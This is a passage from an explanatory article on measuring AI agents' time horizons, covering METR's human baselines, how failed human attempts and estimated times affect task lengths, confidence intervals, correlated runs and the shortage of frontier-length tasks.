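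A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, and the flat stretch covers about four of them, so a straight line is still a fair summary of the whole range. The size of the range supports the long-run trend better than it supports any particular jump. Nguyen and Fithian warn that nothing guarantees a straight line for tasks longer than the ones they studied, which went up to about 30 hours. The week-long tasks in METR's November update are beyond that limit. If they are scarcely harder for agents than day-long tasks, the latest rise represents less progress than it appears to.

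### Horizons on other kinds of work

The method works only where the time a task takes humans predicts whether a model will succeed, and results outside software are mixed. In a 2025 follow-up, METR found similar exponential growth in several fields, but the horizons themselves differed widely. They were about the same for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen, partly because the models interpreted the screen poorly. Kwa mentions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

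A time horizon may not be meaningful for tasks where human time barely predicts whether a model succeeds. METR found little connection between human time and success when models answered questions about videos. In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it, even though price should roughly reflect the hours of work. A 2026 study of a wide range of labour-market tasks by Matthias Mertens and colleagues also found that human time was a poor predictor of success. If success hardly changes with human time, the fitted curve is almost flat, and a tiny improvement can move the 50% point by hours.

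Other evaluators have applied the method to their own tests. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and finds that horizons double about every 4.8 months, rising from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's figures for the same two models were a few minutes and about 12 hours. The growth rates from the two evaluations are fairly similar, but their horizons can't be compared with each other.

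*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measures what a model can do when it has to answer without first reasoning in writing. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the paper's 37 benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 did so on four. Such high scores make the S-shaped curve less suitable. METR's older tasks had a similar problem, because if an agent hardly ever fails, its results don't show the task length at which it would fail half the time.

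Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projected horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that Naam estimates the in-house horizons at an 80% success rate to be about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Projections based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam obtained these projections by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They are not METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The rest would be consistent with METR's warning that its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work.

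The Epoch index doesn't express ability in human time, so it can draw on benchmarks that nobody has timed people on, but its scores are harder to interpret. Evaluators may have to accept this trade-off more often as tasks become too long for people to attempt. One contributor to the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests training AI judges to estimate how long a task would take, or measuring ability in units other than human hours. With other units, METR might be able to tell whether next year's models make researchers ten times as productive, but not whether their time horizon is over 200 hours.

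## Which people should the agent be compared with?

A four-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, so the figure depends on who did the tasks. Evaluators use human completion times to measure how hard tasks are. They also measure how often people finish the same tasks unaided, which is the natural comparison for an agent's intervention-free completion rate.

Measuring difficulty and measuring reliability require different human data. To measure difficulty, evaluators mainly need to be consistent across tasks. If the people they time are equally slow on every task, the ranking of agents and the growth rate stay the same. To measure reliability, evaluators need people who try as hard as they would at work, because someone who gives up out of boredom counts as a failure. METR collected its human data to measure difficulty, and the data are much less suited to measuring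 reliability.

### One task, many times

People vary widely in how long they take to do the same task. METR (2026) used tasks that several people had finished to estimate that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. The logarithms of the times roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.78.

For a task with a median time of one hour, this spread gives the times below. For an agent with a four-hour horizon measured against the median, the last column shows what the horizon would be if the evaluator applied each of the other standards to every task instead.

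| Standard | Time for the task | Agent's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest tenth of attempts | 22 minutes or less | at most 1 hour 28 minutes |
| Median attempt | 60 minutes | 4 hours |
| Arithmetic mean | 81 minutes | 5 hours 25 minutes |
| Slowest tenth of attempts | 163 minutes or more | at least 10 hours 52 minutes |

METR uses the geometric mean, which multiplies n completion times together and takes the nth root. With this kind of spread, it is close to the median, and one very slow person affects it less than the arithmetic mean. Kwa, West and colleagues chose it because it predicted the AI models' performance better (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025, the full paper on METR's original study). In METR's data, the arithmetic mean would make the average times about 25% longer.

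Comparing an agent with the best expert makes sense for testing whether it can outdo everyone, but the fastest time depends on how many people try. With the same spread, the fastest of three attempts at the one-hour task would typically take 32 minutes, and the fastest of 30 would take 13. A fixed percentile, such as the fastest tenth, avoids this problem, but estimating it takes dozens of attempts per task, and METR has only a few for most tasks. The fastest attempt may also come from someone lucky rather than from the best expert.

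Kwa and colleagues checked how much the choice of people mattered by using only the best time on each task, then only the worst. Their main results held in both cases.

### Newcomers and maintainers

METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On the main set of tasks, they work in the same software environment as the agents and may not use AI tools. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times.

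Kwa and colleagues think the people who were timed are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times, but their unfamiliarity with the project lengthens them. To measure the effect of this unfamiliarity, the researchers compared the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories with outside contractors on real issues from that repository. The maintainers then graded the contractors' work.

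| Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Grade for the contractor's work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | acceptable as it was |
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | needed changes first |
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes | acceptable as it was |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | acceptable, with quibbles |

The paper puts the difference at 5 to 18 times. The range is rough because it comes from only four issues, and one of the contractors hadn't quite finished the job. If it held generally, a four-hour horizon would correspond to between 13 and 48 minutes of a maintainer's time.

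The contractors' times were a better guide than the maintainers' to which issues the AI models could fix. The issue in the last row, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes. Judged by that time, it should have been easy for the models, but they never fully succeeded in about 30 runs.

A newcomer's time is therefore probably the better measure of difficulty for an agent, which also starts with no knowledge of the project. But an employer deciding whether to delegate a job should use the time of whoever would otherwise do it. Delegating a five-minute fix saves a maintainer five minutes, not the 81 a newcomer would need, and the maintainer still has to review the fix. Reviews took 3.5 minutes on average, so the maintainer would save little time even if the agent always succeeded.

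Some of a newcomer's time has little to do with the task itself. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. One short task can therefore take longer than another mainly because its instructions are longer. This may help explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI models than 2-minute tasks.

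A change that slows people down can even help an agent. In one task, people and agents had to find a fact in a collection of reports. Kwa and colleagues scrambled the file and folder names and stopped telling the searcher which report to look in. People's time rose from 24 minutes to 53, which would make the task about twice as hard if difficulty were measured by human time, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned the "AR report", and the model often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the file had a slightly different name, and then guessed.

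### What to do with failed attempts

METR's baseliners failed nearly half the time on tasks lasting a minute or more, succeeding in 286 of 558 attempts. METR's own staff did the tasks lasting only seconds and succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. METR calculates a task's length from only the successful attempts.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, estimating how the chance of success on each task grows with time would take many more attempts than METR could afford. Second, people often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models, such as lacking the right expertise, getting interrupted or losing interest. The pay scheme also encouraged baseliners to make a quick guess or give up on a hard task, because they could expect to earn more on the next one.

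Leaving out the failures makes the human times too short on average, because the people who would have taken longest are the most likely to give up. The bias is probably worst on the longest tasks, where the success rate was often below 50%.

Suppose five people attempt a task. Three succeed, after 40, 60 and 90 minutes. A fourth submits a wrong answer after 50 minutes, and a fifth gives up after 180. METR's method uses only the three successes:

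geometric mean = (40 × 60 × 90)^(1/3) = 60 minutes

Survival analysis also uses the failures, by treating each one as evidence that the task would have taken that person longer. After 40 minutes, one person in five has finished, so 80% are still unfinished. The fourth person drops out at 50 minutes, which leaves three people working. One of those three finishes at 60 minutes and one of the remaining two at 90:

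share unfinished after 60 minutes = 80% × 2/3 = 53%

share unfinished after 90 minutes = 53% × 1/2 = 27%

The share falls below half at 90 minutes, so that is the estimated median.

An employer who has to pay for the failures as well might prefer the total time per success:

(40 + 60 + 90 + 50 + 180) ÷ 3 = 140 minutes

The same five attempts give a task length of 60, 90 or 140 minutes. The best choice depends partly on why people failed. If the fourth person guessed to move on to better-paid work, we learn little about the task from those 50 minutes. If the fifth worked hard for three hours, ignoring that attempt would be a mistake.

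Counting people's failed attempts makes AI agents look more capable, because it raises the estimated human time for the tasks the agents have finished. In a reanalysis of METR's data, published on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that this raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. For comparison, changing the 60 minutes in the example to 90, and lengthening every other task by the same proportion, would raise the horizons by 50%.

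In the reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error could turn a four-hour horizon into anything from 1 hour 44 minutes to 9 hours 12 minutes. Including the ordinary uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

Doubling times still changed by less than 10%. The only bias ErnestScribbler could not test is that stronger people may have been given the harder tasks. This would make those tasks look too short relative to the easy ones, and make recent horizons appear to grow too slowly. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test it.

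### Estimated times

Kwa and colleagues estimated 21 of their 169 human times because nobody had produced a valid time for those tasks. They based the estimates on similar tasks and on trial runs by people who had not followed the strict rules. Estimates have largely replaced timed attempts on the week-long tasks that METR added in November 2026.

METR found that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so one estimate is only slightly worse than one person's attempt. Several attempts are much better than either. If four people succeed, the geometric mean of their times has an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length. Taking more estimates may not help as much, since the experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

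SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, shows how the choice of people can distort a trend. Its annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues paid baseliners to try four of the tasks labelled as taking less than 15 minutes. The tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes, while the researchers had assigned 4 minutes to that label. The estimates were about right for two tasks labelled as taking one to four hours.

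Underestimating the times for only the easy tasks made the weaker models look worse than they were. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had similar horizons on both (39 and 51 minutes). The doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks over a similar period. The biased estimates probably explain part of that difference.

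METR suspects the opposite problem with its own longest tasks, whose estimated times may be too long. When estimates are noisy, some tasks rank among the longest partly because their times were overestimated. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. METR's broader correction for noise reduced horizons by 30%, though that figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler found an increase of roughly the same size from counting failures, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too long or too short overall.

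*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from AI models' results, so that evaluators wouldn't need a new human study for every benchmark. This could help with tasks that are too long to pay people to complete. However, human times calculated from AI performance can't be used to test whether human time predicts AI performance, which the time-horizon method assumes.

### How often do people succeed?

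METR can calculate a time horizon for its human baseliners in the same way as for an AI model. Because METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon of around eight hours, but the result was about an hour and a half. They think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low. Taken literally, the figure would mean that an AI model with a two-hour horizon was already more reliable than skilled professionals.

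Scoring rules also affect human success rates. On METR's eight-hour research tasks, the passing score is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, so roughly half of those people must fail regardless of their skill.

The human success rate also falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. Ord estimates that people succeed about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, that would fall to 25% at three hours, 12.5% at six and about 6% at twelve. In METR's data, people succeeded more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks.

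One explanation is that people are better than agents at noticing and repairing their mistakes. Another is that the baseliners differ in ability. Suppose half of them have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half a half-life of nine hours. Their average success rate is then 51% on tasks that take an hour and a half and 20% on tasks that take twelve hours, even though each person's hazard rate is constant. METR's chart of average success is consistent with both explanations, but repeated attempts by the same people on tasks of different lengths might distinguish them.

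Outside METR's tests, people can be far more dependable. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, alyssavance (2022) asked why self-driving cars had made slow progress while AI was advancing rapidly in language and images, and suggested it was because AI benchmarks measure average performance, which isn't enough for a job like driving.

METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Under the simple formula, someone who did 100 such tasks in a row would get them all right 37% to 61% of the time. People routinely finish jobs that involve many more small actions than that, so they presumably catch most of their mistakes or make ones that don't matter.

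A low success rate among human baseliners in METR's data is compatible with people being highly reliable at work. Baseliners try an unfamiliar task once and may earn more by abandoning it, while a worker such as a driver does a familiar job every day and has strong reasons to avoid failure.

Some critics of METR would use the human success curve as the standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that requiring 50% success at every task length is unfair because people also succeed less often on longer tasks. The post instead compares AI models with people at each length, and estimates that models would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027.

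One version of this method defines the horizon as the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* applies this definition to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and gives the result in its title. If well-paid people could do about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, the same method would give a horizon of 35.9 minutes. The post warns against taking the 444 billion figure seriously and calls for better human baselines.

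The crossing point is so unstable because the two curves can be nearly parallel. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 90 minutes, and each doubling of task length lowers their log-odds of success by 0.46. An agent has a 50% horizon of five hours. If its log-odds fall by 0.50 per doubling, the curves cross at about 310 million minutes, but if they fall by 0.55, the crossing is at about 140,000 minutes. An evaluator couldn't measure the slopes accurately enough to tell these cases apart, so crossing points are a poor basis for forecasts until the human data improve.

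### First attempts and practised ones

People usually do better the second time, so evaluators also have to decide how much practice to allow. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, measured both first and repeat attempts. They built tasks on seven websites and made a harder version of each by adding a realistic problem, such as a server error or a message confirming a change that the site had not saved. The instructions and the correct result stayed the same. (The "interventions" in the title are these changes to the websites, not human help.)

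People attempted 140 of the tasks and repeated each one immediately after a reset. The best agent, which used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted all 519. The success rates below for ordinary websites are calculated from the reported rates and drops.

| | Ordinary website | Website with a problem | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first attempt | 76.4% | 66.4% | 10.0 points |
| People, repeat attempt | 80.7% | 75.0% | 5.7 points |
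| Best agent | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 points |

On ordinary websites, the agent came within about four points of people attempting a task for the first time. When something went wrong, the gap was 22 points, or 30 compared with people who had already done the task once. Some of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, since people attempted only about a quarter of the set.

Practice helped people more on the websites with problems (8.6 points) than on the ordinary sites (4.3 points), probably because they knew which problem to expect on the repeat attempt. The agents carried no memory between runs, so people's first attempts are the fairer comparison for Yin and colleagues' test.

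Somebody who processes the same kind of order every week is closer to the practised group, so an employer who wants to replace that person with an agent should compare the agent with that group. If the agent will be able to keep notes from earlier jobs in use, the employer should also let it do so in the test. Otherwise only the person can learn from experience.

### Would people pass a test that allows no help?

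At work, people ask colleagues questions, check instructions with a manager and have their work reviewed. A strict intervention-free test would allow none of this. In METR's repository experiment, one contractor spent 113 minutes on an issue and submitted work that needed changes. In an ordinary team, the reviewer would have asked for the changes, the contractor would have made them, and the team would have considered the job done.

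It would be unfair to compare an agent's unaided completion rate with an employee's ordinary record, which includes work done with help. Suppose a company's accounting staff complete 60% of invoice batches with no questions or corrections, and 95% with the usual review. An agent completes 70% alone. The agent is better than the staff when neither gets help, but the company can't conclude that it would do better than the staff do now. To find out, the company would have to give the agent the same review and see whether it completed more than 95%.

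Both comparisons are useful. The company should test people and agents without help if it wants to run jobs overnight, when nobody is available to answer questions. If it wants to know whether an agent could take over an employee's role, it should give both access to the same help and record how much of their colleagues' time each uses.

### What to report about a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists details that would be just as useful for long-horizon agents. Under the standard, evaluators should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the test conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI one. They should briefly justify summarising the human results with any statistic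 other than the mean or the one they used for the model.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports by AI developers from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

For long tasks, evaluators would also need to report how many attempts failed and why, how well people knew the project, whether they had done the task before, and which times are estimates. A reader could then recalculate a horizon using a different convention, as ErnestScribbler did with METR's data.

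STREAM also covers evaluations with no human baseline. In these cases, evaluators should explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible, give another reference point, such as expert judgement, and describe how they obtained it. This part of the standard will matter more as agents take on tasks that last weeks, because few evaluators can afford to pay several people to spend a month on the same task.

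## How many tasks and runs are needed?

An evaluator needs about 200 independent runs of each agent to tell an 80% completion rate from a 90% one. Showing that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 independent runs with no failures. Most evaluations of long tasks provide less information than this, even with hundreds of runs, because repeated runs of one task add much less information than runs of different tasks.

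A completion rate takes so many runs to measure because each run, however long, gives only a pass or a fail. That result provides at most one bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits if the agent succeeds 99% of the time. Scoring individual steps gives 100 results from a 100-step run. These results are correlated, since an agent that is off track at step 40 is probably still off track at step 41. With a correlation of 0.1 between steps, the 100 scores would still provide as much information as about nine independent ones. But they measure step accuracy, which can be a poor guide to completion.

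### The margin of error

If an agent completes a share p of n independent runs, the usual 95% confidence interval is p plus or minus

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If evaluators repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the agent's true completion rate. For an agent that completes 16 of 20 runs, the margin is 17.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 62% to 98%.

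The formula works badly with few runs or with success rates close to 0% or 100%. If an agent completes all 20 runs, the margin is zero, as if 20 runs had proved the agent perfect. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, repeat a warning from other statisticians that such intervals are often too narrow on small benchmarks. A common alternative is the Wilson interval:

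centre = (successes + 1.92) ÷ (n + 3.84)

margin of error = 1.96 × √(successes × failures ÷ n + 0.96) ÷ (n + 3.84)

This has roughly the effect of adding two successes and two failures to the data. For 20 successes in 20 runs, the interval is 84% to 100%. The two methods give similar answers once there are a few hundred runs:

| Runs, with 80% completed | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
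| 20 | 62% to 98% | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 69% to 91% | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 76% to 84% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. Splitting a benchmark into parts widens the margin because each part has fewer tasks. *Beyond pass@1* reports margins of about 4 to 10 percentage points for each model at each task length, based on 99 tasks. Only 33 of those tasks come from any one field, such as software engineering, so a 50% success rate in a single field would have a margin of about 17 points.

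### Telling two agents apart

A comparison can find a difference that isn't real, or miss one that is. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false difference (the significance level) and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). For two agents with completion rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent runs needed is then approximately

runs per agent = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

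The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For rates of 80% and 90%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 200. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculation of this kind.

| Completion rates to tell apart | Independent runs per agent |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | about 385 |
| 80% and 90% | about 200 |
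| 90% and 95% | about 430 |
| 98% and 99% | about 2,300 |

With only 20 runs per agent, an evaluator would have about a 14% chance of detecting the difference between intervention-free completion rates of 80% and 90%, so failing to find a difference would be very weak evidence that the rates were equal.

Comparing many agents also makes false positives more likely. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce two or three "significant" differences on average. *evalci* therefore requires stronger evidence for each difference when it makes more comparisons.

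### Proving that failures are rare

Suppose a company will use an agent only if it succeeds at least 99% of the time. An agent with a 99% success rate completes n independent runs in a row with probability 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So if an agent completes 299 runs without a failure, the company can claim a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence.

The number of clean runs needed is approximately 3 divided by the highest acceptable failure rate. For 99.9% success, that is about 3,000 runs.

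Good agents often fail this test. An agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time fails half as often as permitted, but it has only a 22% chance of completing all 299 runs. Even an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time has only a 74% chance. The company could allow one failure, but it would then need 473 runs to make the same claim.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. US driving caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a company would have to drive its self-driving cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. That is 3 divided by the rate per mile, as before. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to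 cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety.

The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same during the test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to an engineering mailing list conceded that this assumption is normally wrong, but still found the calculation useful for exposing claims that would lack evidence even in the best conditions. The contributor also objected that it ignores what engineers know about a car before the test, and preferred to calculate how much the driving adds to that earlier evidence. Both points apply to AI agents. For instance, if a developer updates the model halfway through the 299 runs, the earlier runs come from a different agent.

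### Why 600 runs may be worth 171

All these calculations assume runs are independent, but METR runs each task six times. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed at another third. If an agent has already completed a task five times, it will probably complete it a sixth time, so the sixth run adds little information.

Statisticians measure this overlap with the correlation between runs of the same task, ρ. It is 0 if the runs of a task agree no more often than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. The design effect is the factor by which the overlap shrinks the sample:

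design effect = 1 + (runs per task − 1) × ρ

effective number of runs = total runs ÷ design effect

For 100 tasks with six runs each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5. The 600 runs therefore give the same precision as about 171 independent runs (600 ÷ 3.5). At a 50% completion rate, the margin of error is 7.5 points, compared with 4 points for 600 independent runs.

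Adding more runs of the same tasks soon stops helping:

| Runs of each of 100 tasks (ρ = 0.5) | Total runs | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 133 |
| 6 | 600 | 171 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 190 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 200 |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their agents 64 times on each question and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, whose questions require information from several documents. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the third of tasks where its results were mixed, its correlation would be about 0.67, and 600 runs would give about as much precision as 138 independent runs.

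With a fixed budget, it is therefore better to run more tasks than to repeat the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than running 10 tasks 40 times each. However, the paper's basic formula for confidence intervals divides by the total number of runs, as if they were all independent, so it would make the two designs look equally precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) avoids this problem by averaging the runs of each question, then calculating the standard error from the differences between those averages.

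This advice assumes that the evaluator wants to know how the agent would perform on other tasks of the same kind. A company that will use an agent for the same ten jobs every night doesn't need results that generalise beyond them. It would learn more from running each of those jobs 40 times than from running 400 other jobs once each.

Evaluators also can't solve the problem by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its choices vary. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At zero temperature, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples.

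Runs that happen at the same time can also be correlated, because a slow server or a faulty tool can affect all of them. Zhao looked for this in METR's data by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. Zhao found no clear extra correlation within batches, but the test would usually have missed a correlation of 0.1.

### Families of similar tasks

The same arithmetic applies to tasks that resemble one another. METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families, with between 1 and 20 tasks in each. Suppose the 100 tasks in the example come from 25 families of four, and the average results of tasks in the same family have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 100 tasks provide about as much information as 53 unrelated ones. The effective number of runs, already reduced from 600 to 171, falls to about 90.

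Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large after accounting for the shared passages. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, DROP's 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The standard error was 1.88 times as large on a test that repeats each maths problem in ten languages, but only 1.10 times as large on another reading test.

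Many evaluations ignore this kind of overlap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation methods are 40% to 60% too small. Correct margins would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

METR accounts for task families with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws a random sample of families, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It fits a new success curve to each sample and uses the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as its interval. If a horizon depends on a few families, it will vary a lot between samples, and the interval will be wide.

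### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

When an evaluator runs each task k times, "success" can mean a correct result in at least one run (often written pass@k) or in all k runs (pass^k). Pass@k rises with k while pass^k falls, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

*Beyond pass@1* reports that in the original τ-bench study, GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% in all eight attempts. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have completed about 2% of them in all eight attempts. The actual figure was much higher because the agent succeeded consistently on some tasks and failed repeatedly on others.

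The gap is also large for newer models on long tasks. METR's set has 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them (74%) at least some of the time and four (21%) reliably.

Whether an agent must succeed once or every time depends on whether its results can be checked automatically. If a program can check the work, an employer can run the agent several times and keep a version that passes, so one success is enough. If a person has to choose between the attempts, that person is doing part of the job, so the result no longer counts as intervention-free. If the agent runs once a night and nobody checks its work, the employer needs it to succeed every time.

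Evaluators can estimate both figures from the same runs. If an agent succeeds in s of n runs of a task, the estimated chance that two runs would both succeed is

s × (s − 1) ÷ (n × (n − 1))

If four of six runs succeed, the chance that two runs both succeed is (4 × 3) ÷ (6 × 5), or 40%. The chance that at least one of two runs succeeds is 1 minus the chance that both fail, which is 1 − (2 × 1) ÷ (6 × 5), or 93%. Evaluators should calculate these figures for each task and then average them, because using the overall success rate would ignore differences between tasks.

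Requiring every run to succeed also shortens the time horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that the ordinary 50% horizon was on average about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. At that ratio, a four-hour horizon would shrink to about 1 hour 40 minutes.

### Too few tasks at the frontier

The best agents are the hardest to measure, because benchmarks usually have few tasks that are difficult enough for them. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of METR's longest task at the time.

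To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails. It has only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, so a few results can change the estimate a lot. METR found that removing the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. The same change usually moved other models' horizons by only 5% to 10%.

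Results on short tasks also mattered, and improving them could shorten a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply.

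*How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, found a similar shortage in METR's original set. The best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, but only 14 tasks fell in that range. A 50% success rate on 14 independent tasks has a margin of error of 26 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long and none of those between two and four hours. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the critique suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model for such contests.

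METR estimates horizons from a curve fitted to shorter and longer tasks as well as those 14. This makes the estimates more precise, but the extra precision is justified only if the curve has the right shape. One commenter on the critique estimated each horizon using only tasks close to it in length, and found somewhat wider intervals but a similar overall trend.

Small samples therefore weaken comparisons between neighbouring models more than they weaken the multi-year trend, in which horizons have grown by a factor of thousands. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa argues that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

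### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

METR gives several reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take to complete them. The result would also depend more on the choice of method and on any faulty tasks.

Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, close to the 299 in the zero-failure test. If each range covered one doubling of human time, going from one minute to 30 hours would take 11 ranges and about 3,300 tasks, compared with the 228 in METR's set. The tasks would have to be diverse because an agent that fails 1% of the time may fail only on one unusual kind of task, and it would look perfect on a set without that kind.

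To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need scoring errors to affect far fewer than 1% of tasks. If a bug made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would have to give every model a 99% horizon of zero. The same bug would barely change a 50% horizon.

### Getting more from the same budget

The most direct remedy is to build more tasks, but each one is expensive to design and test on people. One of the METR study's authors explains in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that the team made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable margins of error. By February 2026, even the expanded set was nearly too easy for the best models (METR, 2026). The longer tasks METR added in November should help. New tasks improve an estimate only if they measure the same ability as the old ones.

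Hierarchical models get more information from the existing data by analysing all the agents and tasks together. In Nguyen and Fithian's version, tasks in the same family tend to have similar difficulty, and repeated runs are correlated. A task that most agents fail gets a high difficulty estimate even if people finished it quickly. The method assumes that success falls equally steeply with difficulty for every agent, and that the correlation between runs is the same for every agent.

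Sharing one slope between agents reduces noise. When METR tested several curves on task families left out of the fitting, the version with a shared slope made the best predictions. But it lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to a little over 8. If the model was unusually good at long tasks, the shared slope would have hidden some of that strength.

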